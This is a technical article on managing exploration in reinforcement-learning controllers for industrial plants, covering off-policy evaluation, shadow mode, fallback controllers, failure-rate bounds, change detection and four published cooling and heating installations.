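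The entropy bonus biases the value estimates towards states in which many actions are acceptable, and this can change the greedy action. Suppose a pump can run a machine cool, where all three speeds work equally well, or hot, where only high speed is safe. Running cool gives 0.05 less reward a minute. At τ = 0.1, the bonus for choosing evenly among three speeds is 0.11 a minute, so the controller learns to run cool. Setting the sampling temperature to zero stops the random choices, but the value estimates still contain the bonus, so the pump keeps running cool and losing 0.05 a minute. The discounted loss totals 5, half of the pump's total reward.

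A controller can therefore have two temperatures, one for drawing actions and one for the training objective. To remove the bias, engineers have to lower the second during training and then run enough trials for the learner to correct its estimates for actions it had avoided, as with Sarsa. Running the system cool may still be the better choice if operators value the safety margin, but they should then include that margin in the reward instead of relying on a training setting to produce it.

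### Reasons to keep some randomness

If a controller observes everything relevant about the equipment and doesn't have to keep any average within a limit, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any other. Random actions are then useful only for learning. According to Montenegro and colleagues, controllers with random actions usually fail to meet industrial standards for reliability, safety and traceability. The arguments for keeping some randomness apply when the controller can't observe everything relevant, must keep an average within a limit, or has an imperfect policy.

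Hidden state is the best-supported reason that a policy can do worse once its exploration noise is switched off. Suppose a low flow reading can mean either air in the pipe, which clears only at low speed, or debris in the filter, which clears only at high speed. The two are equally common, and the sensor can't tell them apart. A frozen greedy policy always responds to the reading with the same speed, so half the time it never clears the problem. Choosing between the two speeds at random with equal probability clears either problem in two minutes on average. With epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1, the average is over ten minutes because the controller rarely tries the other speed.

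A controller with memory does better without randomness by trying low speed for a minute and then high speed, which takes 1.5 minutes on average. A sensor that distinguishes air from debris would be better still. Randomness is thus a substitute for information, and may be worth keeping when engineers cannot add memory or sensors, provided every action the controller might choose is safe.

A policy without randomness can also enter a loop. If the equipment responds predictably and the controller returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence indefinitely. In *Playing hide and seek*, Neves-Moreira and Amorim (2023) used Q-learning to train a policy that guides workers collecting online orders in a shop away from customers. They kept a small ε, arguing that without randomness an imperfect policy can send the worker in circles, and that random steps may also help in states the policy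 has not seen before.

The researchers tested the policy in a simulation of a real European store, using its layout and recorded shopping trips. Over 500 simulated days, workers following the policy encountered customers 1,025 times a day, compared with 2,072 when they took the shortest routes, but they collected about 12 percent fewer orders. The researchers didn't compare the policy with and without its random steps, so the results don't show whether the randomness helped. When a change in the order of collection made unfamiliar states common, they retrained the policy instead of relying on random steps. A wrong turn in a shop also adds only a few metres of walking, which is far less serious than a wrong command to a compressor.

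A small amount of randomness takes a long time to end a loop. If one of three actions leads out of the loop, epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.01 takes that action about once in 300 steps, which is five hours for the pump. Some loops continue despite the randomness. If the pump switches to high speed above 75 °C and back to medium below it, the temperature may swing around that point all day, and a random command at most delays the next switch. Control engineers usually handle this by separating the two thresholds, for example by switching up at 76 °C and down at 74 °C.

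For other loops, the software can count how often the same states recur without progress and switch to a *fallback controller*, a trusted conventional controller used when the learned policy isn't reliable. Switching also makes sense in unfamiliar conditions, where a random action is no better informed than the greedy one.

Video game research provides some evidence for keeping randomness. Neves-Moreira and Amorim cite the 2015 work by Mnih and colleagues on Atari games, whose controllers played well with a small ε during testing. According to the 2023 tutorial *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, researchers also often train Q-learning with random actions and then evaluate it with ε at zero. In the tutorial's cliff example, a higher ε led to worse scores because the walker fell more often. A game restarts after a mistake, so success with a small ε in Atari gives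 little indication of the damage random actions could do to a machine that has to be repaired.

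## Approving the greedy policy and watching it in service

Once engineers have a policy that works without randomness, they must still decide whether it may run the equipment unattended. They can approve it in stages. They first score it on recorded data, then run it in the background without letting it control the equipment, then give it control part of the time with a fallback controller ready, and finally put it into full operation. A mistake does more harm at each stage, so it is better to find problems early.

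### Scoring the policy on recorded data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data that one policy collected to estimate how well a different policy would do. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, multiplies each recorded reward by a weight and averages the results:

weight = π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

Here π₀ is the old policy's probability of taking the recorded action, and π is the new policy's probability of taking it.

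Suppose the pump ran for a day under epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, and medium was the greedy speed. The engineers score a policy that always runs at medium speed by giving the 1,344 medium-speed minutes a weight of 1/0.933 = 1.07 and all other minutes a weight of 0. They score a policy that always runs at high speed by giving the 48 high-speed minutes a weight of 30 and all other minutes a weight of 0. The second estimate is much noisier, but it is right on average.

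If the pump ran greedily that day, π₀ is 0 for high speed, and there are no high-speed minutes to weight. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that the logs contain no information about the reward of actions the old policy never chose. The missing condition, which *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls *full support*, is that the old policy must give a non-zero probability to every action the new one may take.

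The software may still return a number. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old policy always shows users the same ranking of three items and the new policy shows that ranking only 10 percent of the time. The method counts the other 90 percent as earning zero reward, so if rewards are positive, the new policy looks worse than it is. If the reward is energy use with a minus sign, as for the chiller plants of Luo and colleagues, the new policy looks better than it is, because actions missing from the logs appear to use no energy.

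Ways around the problem help only in special cases. Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness of users, who may click on any item in a fixed ranking. A pump has no equivalent, because it runs at one speed at a time. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* compares cases on either side of a decision boundary. If the pump switches from medium to high at a load of 0.6, minutes with loads just below and just above 0.6 differ in speed but hardly in load. Comparing them shows which speed is better near 0.6, but not how well high speed would work at a load of 0.2.

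Actions also affect later states, so engineers need to score whole stretches of operation by multiplying the weights of successive minutes. At ε = 0.1, half of all ten-minute stretches run entirely at medium speed, but a full hour at medium speed occurs about once in two and a half days. Ten minutes at high speed would have a weight of 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, so in practice engineers can't use the logs to score such a stretch.

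The logs from the exploration period are therefore the last ones engineers can use to evaluate a different policy. Before setting the temperature to zero, engineers should save these logs with the probability of each action taken. They can still use logs from the greedy policy to measure how well that policy performs.

### Running in the background

In *shadow mode*, the policy receives live sensor readings and computes commands, but the software only records those commands while the existing controller runs the equipment. This catches faults that may not appear in simulation, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong unit or a calculation that takes longer than the time between decisions. Engineers can also see how often the two controllers disagree, and under which conditions.

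Shadow mode doesn't show what the policy's commands would have done. The existing controller usually makes no random choices, so its records have the same gap as greedy logs. They also cover only the states that the existing controller reaches. Suppose the policy chooses low speed whenever the water is below 75 °C, while the existing controller runs the pump at medium and holds the water at 70 °C. The engineers see hundreds of low-speed commands, but never see what the policy would do after low speed had warmed the water to 79 °C.

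### Limited operation with a fallback

Next, the policy takes control part of the time, at first in mild conditions and with staff watching. Any safety filter used in training stays in place. The fallback controller takes over if the water passes a set temperature, a reading falls outside the range of the training data, or an operator requests it. Engineers should trigger some takeovers on purpose, because a fallback that has always run the pump by itself may never have had to start from 78 °C with the pump running slowly.

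This stage can also provide randomised logs without random commands. Each morning, the software randomly picks either the policy or the fallback to run the pump that day. The engineers already trust both controllers with the equipment. Because each is picked with a probability of one half, the engineers can use the records to evaluate both. If daily costs have a standard deviation of about 10 percent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.6 percent after 30 days with each controller. That is precise enough to show a saving of 10 percent clearly, but not a saving of 3 percent.

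In full operation, the engineers could still run the fallback controller on one randomly chosen day in twenty. If the policy's results later get worse, the fallback's days help explain why. If both controllers do worse, the equipment or the weather has probably changed, but if only the policy does, it probably no longer suits the equipment.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the policy completes n independent runs without a failure, and each run has the same failure probability p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

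p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials. The approximation is common in drug safety, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The table uses the exact formula for the pump and counts each day as one run.

| Clean days | Upper limit on the chance of a failure per day | Failures a year at that limit |
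|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.4 |

Even 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that a pump fails less than once in ten years would take about 30 years of operation without a failure. Fifty identical pumps could provide the same evidence in about seven months if their failures were independent, but one heat wave can affect all of them in the same week.

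The limit also applies separately to each kind of day. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers use the rule for subgroups of patients, such as an age group. If only ten of the pump's 300 clean days were hot, the limit for hot days is 26 percent. A clean record also covers only the failures that someone looked for, so a pump without a vibration sensor can record 300 clean days while a bearing is failing.

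If the policy fails once in n runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. When engineers change the policy to fix the cause, they should restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. The same applies whenever a greedy learner's updates change its policy, which is a strong reason to freeze the policy before the trial.

### DEPLOY-RL, a procedure for approving policies in simulation

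Simulators can provide far more runs than a plant. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a procedure that turns simulated runs into a decision about a trained policy:

1. The engineers write a *deployment contract*. It specifies the operating conditions the policy must handle (70 percent normal and 30 percent stressful), the highest acceptable probability of failure (5 percent), the accepted rate of wrong approvals (10 percent) and the fallback controller.
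2. The software gives each simulated run a score of 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run). Tail risk measures how bad the worst cases are. A run fails if its score is below 0.8.
3. The software searches for the boundary between conditions in which the policy passes and conditions in which it fails. A statistical model, fitted to the runs so far, predicts the score for untested conditions and how uncertain that prediction is. The next run uses conditions that have a predicted score near 0.8, an uncertain prediction, and a high probability under the contract.
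4. A small neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns a summary of the search into a risk estimate p̂ between 0 and 1.
5. A *conformal* correction, which uses the size of past errors to make new predictions more cautious, adds a margin q to the estimate. To find q, the researchers apply the network to 500 further policies and test each on fresh conditions from the contract. A policy that fails in more than 5 percent of them counts as unsafe and gets an error of 1 − p̂. A safe policy gets an error of 0. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.
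6. The procedure approves the policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05 and refuses it if p̂ is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and the fallback controller runs the plant.

If q is 0.02, the procedure approves a policy with a risk estimate of 0.02, abstains on one with 0.04, and refuses one with 0.10. The margin depends heavily on the 500 policies. If at least 451 of them are safe, q is 0 and the procedure never abstains. If q is above 0.05, it never approves a policy.

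The search in step 3 can also miss rare conditions in which the policy fails badly, because it adds up the three criteria and the one for probability under the contract can reach almost 10, while the other two together never exceed 2.

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on two simulated plants, a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark. On average, 4.4 percent of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method, which relied on disagreement among neural networks. DEPLOY-RL approved or refused 88.6 percent of policies and abstained on the rest, while the competitor reached a decision on 79.8 percent. When the researchers adjusted all methods to decide in 85 percent of cases, the rate of wrong approvals was 4.8 percent for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2 percent for a method that searches for the boundary without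 considering the contract. DEPLOY-RL used 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 for that method. Removing the option to abstain raised wrong approvals to 16.4 percent.

None of these tests involved a live plant. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, 7.2 percent of approvals were wrong. At a 30 percent difference, 19.4 percent were wrong, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2 percent. Jang and colleagues recommend both checking the simulator against the plant and using shadow mode.

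The guarantee is also an average over many policies, which means that at most 10 percent of all the policies assessed are both approved and unsafe. If the procedure approves 20 policies out of 100 and 10 of those are unsafe, the guarantee still holds, although half the approvals are wrong. It doesn't give the probability that a particular approved policy is safe. The policy must also come from the same process as the 500 used for calibration. Engineers who train 30 policies and submit the best one break this assumption, unless they chose the calibration policies in the same way.

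The contract's default of 5 percent is also generous. A run on the simulated paper machine lasts eight hours, so a machine running continuously could fail about once a week and still meet the contract.

Engineers with a fast simulator can test the policy itself instead. If it passes all of 59 runs under conditions drawn at random from the contract, its failure rate in the simulator is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 300 runs, it can fail up to eight times and still meet that limit. This test requires no other policies, and its limit applies to the specific policy tested. DEPLOY-RL makes more sense when simulated runs take a lot of compute and many similar policies need a decision. Neither test can find a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

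### What a greedy controller doesn't notice

The equipment keeps changing after approval. Suppose the pump's current setting earns 0.6 a minute and an unused one earns 0.5. If the current setting drops to 0.4, a greedy learner's estimate falls too, and the learner switches. If the unused setting instead rises to 0.7 after a repair, the learner gets no data on the change and keeps losing 0.1 a minute, or 144 a day. A frozen policy doesn't update, so other software or a person has to watch for both changes.

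The problem affects any controller that rarely tries its worse options. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Garivier and Moulines that if an algorithm's regret after T steps on unchanging equipment is R, then its regret on some equipment that changes at most twice is at least a constant times T/R. An algorithm that loses very little while nothing changes can therefore lose almost in proportion to time after a change. To avoid this, a controller has to try every action about once every √(AT/C) steps, where A is the number of actions and C the number of changes. For three pump speeds and four changes in a year of one-minute decisions, that is one trial of each speed about every ten hours, ignoring constants.

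Scheduled probes of this kind find large improvements quickly and small ones very slowly. The earlier rule for telling two settings apart requires 877 trials of each to detect a gap of 0.1 in average reward, which takes about 290 days at three probes a day. If the engineers know the current setting's average almost exactly, which is realistic after weeks of operation, 185 trials of the other setting are enough. The table gives the times for one operating condition, assuming independent rewards between 0 and 1.

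| Lead of the unused setting | Trials by the earlier rule | Time at three a day | Trials if the current average is known | Time at three a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 12 days | 8 | 3 days |
| 0.2 | 220 | 73 days | 47 | 16 days |
| 0.1 | 877 | 290 days | 185 | 62 days |
| 0.02 | 21,911 | 20 years | 4,612 | 4 years |

Longer probes add less information when successive readings are correlated. An hour-long daily probe collects 60 readings, but if successive minutes have a correlation of 0.9, those are worth only about three independent ones. A one-minute probe, however, may be too short for the water temperature to respond.

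Three probes a day of a setting that is 0.1 worse lose only 0.3 a day, which is too little to justify avoiding them. Danger can justify it. If one low-speed minute in a thousand shuts the machine down, three one-minute probes a day at low speed cause about one shutdown a year.

### Triggers for exploring again

Engineers can wait for a sign that something has changed, most obviously a fall in reward, instead of probing on a schedule. McGough and Forshaw (2022), in *Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for determining task replication in workflows*, describe such a rule for a controller that decides how many copies of a computing task to run. If the average reward from the last m uses of an action moves too far from its expected value, the controller raises ε for a while. They tested the controller only in simulation and don't report what this rule contributed.

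A fall in the current setting's reward shows up much sooner than an improvement in another setting, because every minute gives a reading of the current one. For a setting that keeps the machine within its limits 60 percent of the time, a fall of 0.1 in reward equals three standard errors after about four hours if the minutes are independent, or after about three days if their correlation is 0.9. With one check a day, an alarm set at three standard errors goes off falsely about once a year for each pump, and about once a week across fifty pumps.

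Prediction errors can give an earlier warning than the average reward. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, compare the value that the controller estimated k steps ago with what has happened since:

D = | V(k steps ago) − discounted rewards since then − γᵏ · V(now) |

V is the total future reward that the controller expects from a state. If V is 10.0 for the pump and the pump earns 0.1 a minute, D is zero. If the reward halves for ten minutes while the estimates stay the same, D rises to 0.48. In the experiments, the controllers started a period of exploration whenever D passed a threshold. This worked better than exploring at regular intervals on two Atari games for which the timing is shown in detail.

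A large prediction error is a good reason to try something new in a video game, but on a live system it may mean that a bearing is failing, and random commands could then damage the pump further. Pîslar and colleagues also adjust the threshold automatically so that exploration starts at a chosen average rate. On a plant, this would trigger exploration even when nothing had changed, so engineers should keep the threshold constant instead.

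Repairs, new parts and changed tariffs are the easiest triggers to use, since staff know about them in advance. They are also the most likely to improve an unused setting. Besson and colleagues describe two cases in which researchers have dropped scheduled probes. In one, all actions change at the same moment, so the results of any action reveal the change. In the other, rewards can only fall. Wear on a pump often fits the second case. Between repairs, a greedy learner may need no probes, because an unused setting that has become worse does no harm until the learner tries it, and trying it corrects the estimate. After a repair, the learner can no longer assume that rewards only fall.

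| Reason to explore again | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Falling reward | The current action, or the whole plant, has become worse | Improvements in unused actions |
| Prediction errors | The plant responds differently to the commands in use | Changes that affect only unused actions |
| Maintenance or changed equipment | Known changes, including some that improve unused actions | Wear and faults that nobody has recorded |
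| Scheduled probes | Improvements in any action that the schedule includes | Small improvements, for months or years |

Many algorithms combine probes with a change detector. In *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018), the detector compares the two halves of an action's most recent results, and uniform sampling of all actions supplies the data. Such methods often require the expected number of changes in advance. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) avoids this requirement by lowering the rate of probing over time, which generally gave lower regret in simulations than probing at a constant rate.

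A detector with good theoretical guarantees can still be useless in practice. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, report that the test in the well-known method MASTER doesn't trigger until a run is at least 143 billion steps long. At one decision a minute, that is about 270,000 years. Engineers can check their own detector by adding an artificial change to recorded data and measuring how long it takes to respond.

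### Who decides, and what to reset

These algorithms start exploring again by themselves. On a live system, software acting on its own should only make changes that reduce risk, such as raising an alarm or handing control to the fallback. Random trials should resume only if the person responsible for the equipment's safe operation approves them, with advice from whoever maintains the policy. The approval should name the actions the controller may try, the conditions, the end date, and the events that stop the trials early. That person can approve a schedule of probes once, in advance, as long as a repair or an alarm suspends it.

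When the detector of Huang and colleagues finds a change in any action's rewards, their method deletes the reward history of all actions. They argue that finding out whether the best action has changed is about as hard as learning from scratch, and that selective deletion helps only if someone knows what kind of change to expect. Besson and colleagues found both approaches competitive in simulation, though the theoretical results are slightly stronger for deleting everything.

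Engineers often know what has changed. If a new fan affects only the fan's settings, they can keep what the controller has learned about the other settings. This matters because a full reset of three pump speeds would take almost two days of trials, at 877 trials per speed, even if the rewards were independent. "Deleting" old records should only mean that the learner stops using them, because engineers still need them to investigate faults and to compare the plant before and after the change.

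If the safety filter has widened its limits based on measurements from the old equipment, it should also go back to its original, more cautious limits. The count of clean runs restarts from zero when the policy changes or when a repair changes the equipment enough to affect failures. A new greedy policy goes through shadow mode and limited operation like the first one, although the engineers may shorten these stages if it chooses the same actions as the old one in nearly all recorded states.

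## How real installations have handled exploration

Researchers have published few accounts of learned controllers on working equipment, and fewer still explain how the controller explored. The four that are detailed enough to compare describe a factory heating network in Germany, two server rooms in China, a Google server floor, and the chiller plants of two large facilities.

### A controller that explored only in a simulator

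Lademann and colleagues studied the heating network of the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler adds heat, and a tank stores heat for later use. The controller did all its exploring in a simulator, which the researchers calibrated with measurements from the plant. Over two days of checks, the simulator's totals were off by 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

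The table compares the learned controller with the factory's rule-based one, over 90 days in the simulator and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Simulator, rule-based | Simulator, learned | Real network, rule-based | Real network, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
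| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In the simulator, the learned controller cut costs by 18 percent. On the real network, it cost 4 percent more than rule-based control and fell three times as far short of the target temperature. The real runs started with different amounts of heat in the tanks, and three days is only 1,440 decisions, so the difference in cost could be chance, though the temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way.

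In both settings, the controller kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never ran the second heat and power unit. If the simulator undervalued that unit, a greedy learner on the real network would probably never correct the error. Lademann and colleagues consider learning on the real network feasible but left it for future work.

They don't report whether the controller still drew its actions at random in service or always took the most probable one. Their training method, PPO, produces a policy that engineers can run either way, and random draws could explain some of the switching.

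### Learning from an older controller's records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, without a simulator or random trials on the plant. Every five minutes, the policy sets the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units. The training favours commands with a high predicted value and penalises commands that differ from the recorded ones. It also penalises commands for which a learned model of the room gives inconsistent predictions forwards and backwards in time.

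The finished policy always gives the same output for the same readings, and the software averages the policy's last five outputs to smooth the commands. The data centre's operator first let the policy control only four units in each room. After those tests went well, the policy controlled six and then all of them.

The policy used 14 to 21 percent less cooling-unit energy per unit of server energy than the existing PID controllers, the standard feedback controllers in industry. The highest figures, 20 and 21 percent, compare one to two days of the policy in autumn with two days of PID control in May, so colder water may explain part of the difference. Energy use also fell when the researchers switched from PID control to the policy in autumn while the water temperature stayed steady, so the saving is probably real, but its size is less certain.

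The measure also leaves out the energy needed to chill the water, and the policy saved fan power partly by opening the valves a little wider. Zhan and colleagues saw no clear change in the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but each check covered only about two days.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours (about 83 days) in 2024 without breaking a temperature limit. If the days are independent, the chance of a violation is below about 3.5 percent a day, with 95 percent confidence.

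A controller trained on records can still be unsafe. On a small test installation with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with several others, including one trained with conservative Q-learning, a widely used method for learning from records. That controller used little energy but let the air get too warm. Their own policy kept the air below the temperature limit in every six-hour test. They also found that giving less weight to the recorded commands could save more energy, up to a point, so some of the possible saving lay outside what the old controllers had done.

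### When the records teach too little

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that ran dozens of air-handling units on a Google server floor. The old PID controllers had kept conditions so steady that engineers could not learn from their records how fans and valves affected temperature and air pressure. The researchers therefore let the new controller explore on the live floor for three hours, starting from a model that predicted no change.

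Every 30 seconds, the software moved each fan speed and valve opening by a random amount:

new command = old command + a random change between −Δ and Δ

It then limited each command to a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The limit Δ kept each change small to reduce wear. Since each command started from the last one, the settings drifted through the range, which gave the air time to respond. After 360 steps, the random moves stopped and the controller began using the learned model to plan ahead. It carried out the first step of each plan, then planned again 30 seconds later.

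To find out whether the random trials were necessary, the researchers built two other models and used each of the three to control the floor for about a day. One model learned from a week of PID records, 56 times as much data as the random trials provided. The other learned from three hours of certainty-equivalent control, so the experiment was also a rare test on real equipment of how such a controller gets stuck.

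| Data used to build the model | Readings close to both targets | Cost of power and water at those readings |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 86% | 110 |
| One week of PID records | 77% | 118 |
| Three hours of certainty-equivalent control | 88% | 140 |

The controller built on greedy data kept the temperature and pressure on target but cost 27 percent more to run than the one built on random trials. An operator watching only the temperatures would not have noticed the difference. The incoming water was somewhat warmer on the day the greedy controller ran, but the controller built on random trials was also the cheapest in each of the four combinations of water temperature and server load that the researchers compared. Each controller ran the floor only once, however, so another three hours of data might have produced a different gap.

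Luo and colleagues had the same trouble with the chiller plants, which cool a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The old rule-based controllers had left almost a year of records, in which many commands never changed. Neural networks trained on these records predicted energy use well from conditions such as the weather, without using the commands. Their accuracy therefore did not show that they could help choose commands that save energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

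The engineers found the fault by changing one command at a time in the model and comparing its response with what experts expected. For example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. They wrote a few dozen such checks and used the combined score to decide whether to deploy each new model. Giving the networks fewer and better-chosen inputs solved part of the problem. The model still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the engineers discarded the old records and trained only on data from the new controller, which left them with about a tenth as much data.

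### Exploring throughout the trial

The chiller controller explored throughout its tests, in 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 a day on the days it ran. Over a three-month trial on alternate days, it made at most about 650 exploratory decisions at each site.

The software drew these actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β · score), where β was 0.01. Luo and colleagues call β the exploration temperature, but it multiplies the score, so this low value means a lot of randomness. If the scores are in the normalised units used to train the networks, the draw is almost uniform. If they are in kilowatts, an action that uses 100 kilowatts less than another is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

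Most of the candidates were small changes from the previous settings, so even a uniform draw usually changed little. The software also discarded any candidate that broke one of 59 limits on commands, or that the networks predicted would break one of 24 limits on readings such as water temperature. Fixed rules decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

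The controller used 9 percent less energy than the rule-based controller on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building, including the energy used while exploring. If exploratory decisions used 20 percent more energy than the others, which is only an assumption, they would have added about 1 percent to the total.

To make the comparison fair, the engineers ran the two controllers on alternate days, discarded the first two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They had also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the saving might be larger at an ordinary plant. But the savings may not hold for a whole year, because the tests ran between the hot and cold seasons and the reinforcement learning controller saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high.

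The advantage grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller benefited from more data, software fixes or cooler weather, but they had no time to test these explanations separately. The results therefore don't show how much exploration contributed.

### Limits, handovers and sensors

The factory and the chiller plants both kept their old rule-based controllers as fallbacks, but they return control to the learned controller under different conditions. In the factory, the old controller takes over if the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves a set range, which is 45 to 85 °C during production. The learned controller resumes automatically once the temperature returns to that range. The software also prevents a heat and power unit from stopping within three hours of starting, which limits wear.

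At the chiller plants, the rules took over if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Staff at either company could also switch it off. An operator then had to turn it back on by hand, which is slower but ensures that someone looks at the cause first. Automatic resumption suits a warm water tank that recovers by itself, but it could let a controller repeat the same mistake all night.

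Much of the trouble at the chiller plants came from the limits. Facility managers had never had to write down all their rules in a form that software could check, and some of the rules contradicted each other, so at times no action satisfied all of them. In other cases, the limits prevented the new controller from taking actions it would have chosen, even though the old controller took them. The engineers found this by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and they relaxed the limits together with Trane, the company that supplied the building management system. More exploration could not have solved the problem, since the limits applied to exploratory actions too.

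Sensors also caused trouble. Some were stuck on one value, and others reported in different units from the limits. At one chiller plant, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F water. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce 47 °F water and break the limit. Engineers should therefore treat a sensor calibration like a repair when deciding whether to recheck a frozen policy.

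### The four installations compared

| Installation | Where the controller explored | Policy in service | Limits and fallback | Result against the existing controller | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory heating network (Lademann and colleagues) | Simulator | Frozen; random or greedy choice not reported | Temperature range; automatic handover to fixed rules and back | Cost 4% higher, larger temperature shortfall (3 days) | Simulator did not match the plant |
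| Server rooms in China (Zhan and colleagues) | No random trials; 15 to 20 months of records | Greedy; retraining possible every few months | Penalty for leaving recorded commands; four units, then six, then all | 14–21% less cooling-unit energy per unit of server energy | No violations reported; the highest savings compare different seasons |
| Google server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | Live, for three hours | Greedy, with continued model updates | Safe range and maximum step for each command | Cost 17.9% lower | Old records too uniform |
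| Two chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | Live, in 5% of decisions | Exploring, retrained daily | 83 limits; fixed rules take over, an operator hands back | 9% and 13% less energy | Conflicting limits, faulty sensors, old records too uniform |

The figure of 17.9 percent is the one given for Google's controller in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

Both controllers that explored live performed better than the ones they replaced, and the only controller that did worse had learned entirely in a simulator. Four cases are too few to conclude that where the controllers explored made the difference. The factory test lasted only three days, and the Chinese data centre saved energy without any random trials. Nobody has tested why its records were enough. Those records covered a longer period than the others, and the researchers made strong assumptions about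 the physics of the room, but Google's researchers also built the floor layout into their model.

The two live cases show that exploration can be restrained. Google's lasted three hours and stayed within ranges already seen on the floor. Exploration at the chiller plants lasted months but used only commands that had passed all the checks.

### What the published cases leave out

None of the four reports describes an exploratory action that damaged equipment, but live exploration took place at only three sites. By the formula for clean records, three sites without damage are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with damage at up to 63 percent of sites. This assumes that the three sites are typical. An operator whose controller damaged a compressor has little reason to publish, and a company that went back to its old rules has hardly more. The true record is therefore probably worse than the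 published one, by an unknown amount.

Reported savings have the same bias. In 2016, Google reported that neural-network recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 percent. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, this figure was later criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from 2026, treats the chiller plants as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may have used predictive controllers, which plan with a model. That distinction matters less for exploration, since Google's predictive controller also needed random trials to learn its model.

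All four installations heat or cool something. Air and water take minutes to change temperature, so a fallback has time to act, and each plant already had a working conventional controller. Exploration may be riskier on faster or more fragile machines, such as the walking robot that broke a leg.

The reports also don't cover what happens in the years after exploration stops. At the chiller plants, exploration continued until the trial ended. At Google, each model controlled the floor for about a day in the comparison. Lazic and colleagues say that longer operation may require new exploration to handle rare conditions and gradual changes in the equipment, but they did not study when to start it. The longest continuous test that Zhan and colleagues describe in detail ran a greedy policy on four cooling units for 14 days.
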